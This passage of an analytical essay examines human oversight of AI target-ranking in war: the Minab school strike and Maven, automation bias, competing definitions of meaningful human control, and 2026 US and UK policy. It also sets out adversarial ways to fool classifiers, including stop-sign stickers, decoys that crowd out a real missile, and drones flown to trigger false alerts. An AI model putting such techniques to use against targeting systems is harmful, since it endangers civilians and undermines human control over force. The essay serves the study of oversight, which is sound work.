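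The main published finding comes from a UN fact-finding mission. In September, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026). The mission also concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding.

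Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the internal investigation. The site was once part of a military compound, and US intelligence still classified it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that the school was separate from the base by 2017 and had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

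Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The officials therefore named over-reliance on AI as one contributing failure, along with old intelligence, the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians. Central Command's team had been cut from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

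No public evidence shows that a machine ranking caused the error. The classification was wrong before Maven received it, and nobody has shown that Maven scored the site wrongly or that planners would have left it off a list they made by hand. Central Command already gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's naval force, so a ranking method that worked as intended could have put a site labelled as one of the force's facilities near the top. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

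If the unnamed officials are right, the evidence connects the error to how people used the software. Staff appear to have assumed that a check was taking place when it was not, and to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is a form of automation bias. A display that showed when someone last verified each target's classification could make that assumption harder to maintain. In Minab, a date several years old might have prompted someone to look at a recent image.

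After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but there is no published figure for how many it misses. Staff who expected such a check before it was added may now rely on it heavily.

### Errors that never reach an inquiry

These cases involved pressures that experiments rarely reproduce. Rogers had to think about a gun battle, a jammed gun and two other ships. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked its normal communications links, and the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who might have questioned the Minab target. An experiment that gives each participant a working display and a single task omits these pressures.

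Accident inquiries can't show how often operators fail to catch a machine's mistake. Suppose crews receive 50 wrong recommendations, reject 48 and act on two, with fatal results. Investigators will study the two, and anyone who reads only their reports could conclude that crews always accept wrong recommendations. The 48 rejections may be recorded only in a log. The Army's report on the Kuwait drone says that US and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks, but this doesn't show how many times a person corrected the system.

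Early accounts are also unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists the errors in Crowe's first description of Iran Air Flight 655. He said the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying faster than it was. These errors all made the decision to fire look more reasonable. Fogarty's inquiry corrected them within weeks, but the military was investigating itself, and the published report has many deletions. According to Roberts, reports that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters became widely known only in 1992. Unnamed officials' statements about Minab could need similar correction.

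The records an inquiry needs may not exist for AI systems. Hehir writes that when the US faced questions about civilian deaths from strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. The Aegis tapes, by contrast, preserved what each console displayed and which buttons the operators pressed. A similar log of every target that software recommends, including those people reject, would let investigators count how often reviewers caught mistakes and how often they missed them.

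## What meaningful human control requires of a learned ranking

A log of the targets that reviewers approved and rejected would show how often they caught a mistake, but not how many mistakes they must catch, or how much they must understand, before people can be said to control the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", and many alternatives have followed. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives (such as "sufficient") and nine nouns (such as "judgment") that people combine to describe the human role, and they find no international agreement on a definition. The experts in the repertory-grid interviews agreed with each other just as little.

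### What the rival accounts ask for

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the best-known philosophical account and sets two conditions. The first, "tracking" (unrelated to radar tracking), requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the history of the system's design and use to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

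Suppose the commander at the airfield wants to spare airliners. A network trained on past flights gives airliners low threat ratings, but if nearly all the airliners in its training data flew above 20,000 feet, it may be responding to altitude. In that case, its rating will rise when an airliner descends to land, even though the commander's reason for sparing the aircraft, that it carries passengers, hasn't changed. On this account, the network was never under proper control, even when its ratings were right.

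This explains why pressing an "approve" button isn't enough. It also allows for control without separate approval of every shot, provided the system does what its users have reason to want. That is hard to test because nobody can list every situation in which the commander's reasons would change the right answer, so a trial can find failures but can't establish that there are none. An army may also be tempted to meet the responsibility condition only on paper, by naming an officer who has little power over the system. Boardman and McNeish mention the term "moral crumple zone" for such an officer, who takes the blame for a machine they could hardly influence.

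In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wants states to keep these weapons away from civilians and have them supervised by people who can step in and switch them off. It argues that the laws of war bind people, and that a commander can't judge whether an attack is lawful without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit.

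The output of a network that turns 26 inputs into one number, like Taşdemir and Atan's, would be hard to explain well enough to pass a test of explanation. But the proposed bans concern weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention, so they don't cover a priority list from which an officer chooses. The Red Cross has separately urged states to keep AI in conflict subordinate to human judgment, according to the journalism network GIJN. That request covers a ranking, but it is much less specific than the proposed bans.

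The American standard is looser. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The argument for this flexibility is that a ship's last-ditch defensive gun and a planned strike on a building need different kinds of human involvement. With the gun, most of the judgment may come when the captain decides to switch it on. But the directive states no minimum, so it is hard to say what would violate it.

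The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A ranking built into a Patriot battery is part of a weapon system, but one produced by planning software such as Maven arguably is not, even though a wrong entry in either ranking could lead to a strike.

Boardman and McNeish, who work at Britain's defence research laboratory, build on four years of work by a NATO research group. In the group's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system, so as to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

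- freedom to choose among the possible actions
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and intervene
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

Replacing a rule-based ranking with a learned one would affect some of these dimensions more than others. The officer at the airfield would still have 240 seconds before the fighter-bomber arrives and the authority to withhold fire, but would probably find the system harder to understand and predict. An officer who can't understand or predict the system may use that time and authority badly.

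One operator can rarely supply all six. Boardman and McNeish therefore look for control across the life of a system, including its requirements, training data, testing, crew training, rules of engagement and commanders' limits on where it operates. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, likewise notes that choosing targets can involve hundreds of people over months. A tester could have spent weeks examining the training set, which an officer with 40 seconds can't do.

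This account is the most realistic and also the easiest to abuse. If everyone shares control, each person can assume that someone else did the checking, as staff seem to have done before the strike on the school in Minab. Sharing control helps only if particular people at each stage have the information to find a fault and the power to stop the system.

### The military case for fewer individual approvals

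Speed is the usual argument for reviewing fewer engagements one by one, but there are others. Boardman and McNeish note that real-time supervision may fail when an enemy cuts the communications link, when there are more machines than people can watch, or when the data is too complex to take in. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). An army that required approval for every shot could not use those drones when the jamming worked.

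A hurried review may also be worth little. If operators accept nearly everything, their approval takes time and gives commanders false assurance, and the time might be better spent on testing. Older weapons offer a precedent for operating without a review of each target. Schraagen describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which date from the 1970s and defend ships automatically. Operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as speed and angle of approach, switch the gun on, and can disable it. The gun then fires at anything that matches, including friendly objects.

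The precedent is strongest where people can state the limits plainly and few civilians are nearby. A gun applies a limit on speed just as the captain understands it. But if the limit is "anything the network classifies as a tank", the captain can't tell in advance which tractors the network will mistake for tanks. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon has used, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

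War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that present methods of oversight can't keep up with targeting at machine speed. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay human and use the same technology to improve oversight. Armies that plan to replace individual reviews with tests may drop the reviews without paying for the tests. The Pentagon's office of operational testing, which would examine autonomous weapons under a bill now in Congress, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

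### The rules in December 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the American directive and ordered a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have approved a new one without announcing it. The basic terms are also in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions instead of starting again.

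Trump's memorandum gives some indication of what the revised directive may require. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. But the definition covers AI across national security, and the revised directive could still set stricter requirements for weapons.

In April 2026, Pentagon officials approved a new targeting doctrine, which they have not released. Bloomberg reporters saw it, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* carries their account. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop, where a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine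 also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for priorities and for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add a list of what a system must have. According to the Arms Control Association, the list includes supervision by operators, a way to intervene or shut the system down, a fallback to manual control, enough data for monitoring, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the evidence that accident inquiries lack.

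NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. The list mostly concerns the machine, so a system could have every item on it and still be used by someone who spends five seconds on each target. The duty to record "logic" is also hard to meet for a learned ranking. An army can easily store the inputs, output and model version, but an investigator couldn't find a reason to assess in a file of network weights. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill.

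British policy also relies on a loose phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", which dates from 2022. The Ministry of Defence says it requires this in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and that it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought them out of date. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, later said that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, since Britain's adversaries won't accept the same limits. He also said this was consistent with existing policy, according to the Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*. That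 may well be true, because "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web illustrates this ambiguity. The system would combine data from many sensors and help people prioritise targets by the threat they pose. In an example given by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a ship detects drones heading for a base, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat. Documents that describe British targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception" suggest a different arrangement, in which people see only the cases that software refers to them. The most important design decision would then be what counts as an exception. The ministry could call either arrangement context-appropriate.

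No treaty settles what meaningful human control requires. Government experts have met in Geneva since 2017 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their mandate is to work out the elements of an agreement by consensus, so a single government can block the result. GIJN describes the talks as stalled. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but such a ban might not affect a ranking that leaves the final choice to a person.

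### What review time buys

None of these rules specifies how long a review should last. Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 are wrong. Assume that a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each nomination catches 30% of the errors, one who spends five minutes catches 80%, and neither rejects a correct nomination. No published study has measured these catch rates for real target reviews.

| Review of 100 nominations | Reviewer's time | Errors caught | Errors approved |
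|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on each | 33 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| 5 minutes on each | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 | 2 |
| 5 minutes on the 20 least certain, 20 seconds on the rest, if 6 errors are among the 20 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 6 | 4 |
| The same, if only 2 errors are among the 20 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 4 | 6 |

The full review, at five minutes per target, takes one analyst nearly eight hours longer than the quick one and stops five more wrong strikes. Ten analysts could finish it in 50 minutes, so when an army says it has no time for the full review before planned strikes, the problem is partly staffing.

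The last two rows show the appeal of using the machine's confidence to direct reviewers. If errors cluster among the low-confidence nominations, reviewers catch twice as many errors in two hours as they do in the quick review. If confidence doesn't predict errors, the 20 low-confidence nominations contain only a proportionate share of them, and most of the extra time is wasted.

Review time is also a poor measure of scrutiny. A reviewer who spends five minutes rereading the same flawed data the software used may catch no more errors than one who spends 20 seconds. But a recent satellite image might show almost at once that a target is outdated. A rule on review would therefore work better if it specified the evidence reviewers must see, preferably including some that the ranking didn't use, and allowed enough time to examine it.

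### Cue lists and reasons

The advice on display design came mostly from work with written rules or scripted aids. Each piece of advice depends on an assumption about the ranking that may not be true of a learned one.

The Navy's guideline to list every cue with its current value depends on people knowing which cues the program uses, as they do when the program follows written rules. If the program is a network that takes in named criteria, the display can list those inputs, but the list won't show which of them matter in a given case. If the network classifies images, its inputs are pixels, and there may be no cues in the officer's sense.

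Networks can also rely on features nobody meant them to use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. The hospital system helps predict who has pneumonia if one hospital treats sicker patients, but it is not a sign of disease. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. A threat classifier could similarly learn to recognize the range where an army filmed enemy vehicles. An officer who checked a list of speed, size and heading would see nothing wrong, and retraining could change what the network relies on without changing the list.

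An adversary can fool a network with changes that would not fool a person. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier took it for a speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car, while a human driver would still have seen a stop sign. This is a good reason to show the officer the camera image beside the label, but that safeguard helps much less with a distant aircraft, for which the officer has no picture.

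Relying on the reasons given for a score requires a stronger assumption, that they are faithful, meaning they describe what produced the score. The bars in the Navy's design are faithful because the program takes them directly from the arithmetic that produces the score. For many networks, a separate method has to estimate which inputs mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested some of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by scrambling what a network had learned. Some methods still highlighted almost the same parts of the image, so they can't have been explaining the network's decision, even though an officer could find the highlighting convincing.

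Testers can check an explanation by changing the input it cites. If the display attributes a high rating to speed, lowering the speed and rerunning the model should lower the rating. The officer can't do this during an engagement, but a laboratory can do it thousands of times before the system enters service. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

Designers can also avoid the problem for some tasks. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can read directly, and disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. A model could learn from data how many points to add for each speed or altitude and then total them, which would give exact bars like the Navy's. That might work for ranking radar tracks by a few dozen cues. It would not explain a label from an image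 classifier, so people might be able to read how DigitalCrew's planned ranking calculates its scores, but not how the classifier produced the labels those scores depend on.

Agreement between systems can give an officer another kind of reason to trust a classification. The new American doctrine suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel one object in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same object one time in a hundred, so an officer can reasonably be more confident when they agree. If they learned from the same flawed data and make identical errors, both are wrong one time in ten, and their agreement provides no additional evidence.

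The errors of real systems are probably neither fully independent nor identical. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one benchmark, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A display that reports agreement should therefore tell the officer whether the systems share sensors or training data.

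### Threat levels and alerts

Officers told the Navy's researchers that the words High, Medium and Low were precise enough. Their advice depends on the scores being calibrated, or at least on High meaning the same thing from month to month. With fixed weights, a score of 0.67 always stands for the same sum, but the meaning of a learned score can drift.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 tracks are rated High and 10 of those are hostile. After retraining, the network gives higher scores overall, and 50 tracks are rated High, including the same 10 hostile ones. The order of the tracks may be unchanged, in which case a test of the ranking would not reveal the problem. But only a fifth of High tracks are now hostile, while the officer has learned to expect half. If the officer had been shown numerical scores, he or she might have noticed that they had risen. The designer can correct the cut-offs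 after each retraining if the true identity of enough tracks is known.

Miscalibration is harder to correct in unfamiliar conditions. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods for making a network's predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. Calibration got worse with every method as the data departed further from the training data, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee it elsewhere. A classifier's confidence is therefore least reliable when a new kind of drone appears, which is when the crew would most want to know how far to trust it.

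Alert thresholds depend on the same probabilities. In the earlier example, interrupting a commander during an engagement was worthwhile only if the chance of a real threat was above 40%. If the network is overconfident, and the threats it rates at 40% are real only 20% of the time, such alerts do more harm than good. Thresholds also rely on a stable rate of false alarms. An enemy can raise that rate by flying cheap drones to set off alerts until the crew turns the alerts off.

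If people see only the exceptions, the threshold matters much more. When an ordinary display misses an alert, the track stays on the map, where the officer may still notice it. In a system that is autonomous by default, no person judges a case that the software wrongly treats as routine.

### List length and updates

The case for a short list depends on a stable error rate. Suppose that when aircraft are unfamiliar, the chance that the list includes the most dangerous track falls from 80% to 40% for a one-entry list, from 95% to 70% for three entries, and from 98% to 90% for five. With a 40-second window and the same reading speed as in the earlier example, the chances of success change as follows.

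| Entries shown | Familiar aircraft | Unfamiliar aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 37% |
| Three | 74% | 54% |
| Five | 61% | 56% |

The longest list goes from worst to best, though only by a little. A designer who tested the system on familiar aircraft would have chosen one or three entries and had no reason to reconsider. Decoys are a more direct attack. If the network rates six decoys as cruise missiles, they can fill all five lines and leave the real missile off. Decoys can also fool written rules, but the defender can read the rules and work out which decoys would pass. The defender has to test a network to find this out, and the enemy may find out first.

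The arithmetic on update intervals assumed that errors were independent from one reading to the next, so averaging ten readings removed most of them. Suppose a classifier mistakes the light aircraft for a cruise missile in 20% of video frames. If the errors are independent, a majority of ten frames will be misclassified only about 0.6% of the time. But consecutive frames show the same aircraft from the same angle in the same light. If the mistake persists until the angle changes, the ten frames will be either all wrong or all right, and the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time.

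A minimum gap does no better here, because it relies on noise moving the scores much less than real changes do. A false label raises the light aircraft's score by 0.32, far more than any sensible gap, so the display moves the aircraft up at once, as it would for a real change. For a learned ranking, the designer might delay a change of label until the new label has persisted through a change of viewing angle, though that may take too long in a short engagement.

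The model behind a learned ranking may also be replaced, a kind of update that written rules seldom undergo. Officers gradually learn when to doubt a system, and a new version can make this knowledge wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that an update that made an AI more accurate could make the people using it perform worse if it introduced errors where they had learned to trust the AI.

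Trump's memorandum forbids vendors from making material changes to a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, but this doesn't ensure that crews learn of the changes. Crews would need to know which tracks the new version ranks differently, and to practise on those tracks before relying on it.

### What the change of method leaves alone

Many of the display findings are about how people use a display, so they still apply when an army replaces the software behind it. People watching the simplified Aegis display made more mistakes when there were more hostile tracks, and that result doesn't depend on how a program would have ranked them. With a learned ranking, an officer returning from an interruption still has to rebuild the same picture, and a moving line is just as easy to click by mistake. In experiments with scripted aids, participants saw only labels and recommendations,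 so the code behind them could affect participants only through what they believed about it or the pattern of its errors.

Designers can therefore probably still follow the general advice to keep the evidence within reach, avoid hiding low-rated tracks, let operators put off minor alerts and keep the order steady. They can't carry over list lengths, cut-offs and alert thresholds, because these depend on how often a system is wrong and in what way. Designers have to measure them again for each learned ranking and after each retraining. The few trials of working learned aids did not measure how often people caught the aids' mistakes, so designers can't get the numbers from those trials either.

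Written rules can also be unsafe. The Patriot software that classified a British Tornado as a missile was applying stored criteria that were too broad for the conditions. A learned ranking might make so few errors that it is safer than written rules, even if people are worse at catching those errors.

Suppose that in familiar conditions, written rules produce 10 errors per 100 decisions and officers catch half, leaving 5. A learned ranking produces 2, but officers find it harder to question and catch only a tenth of them, leaving 1.8. In unfamiliar conditions, suppose officers catch the same shares, but the rules produce 12 errors, leaving 6, and the learned ranking produces 20, leaving 18. The learned ranking then leaves fewer errors overall as long as unfamiliar conditions account for less than about 21% of decisions.

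The choice therefore depends heavily on how often war is unfamiliar. Schraagen endorses the political scientist Jon Lindsay's argument that AI needs large amounts of data and stable collective judgments, and that war destroys both. A battery that watches the same airliners every day may face unfamiliar situations far less than 21% of the time for a decade, then well over 21% of the time on the first morning of an attack, when it makes most of its decisions to fire. Years of quiet operation can thus make Lindsay's argument look too pessimistic.
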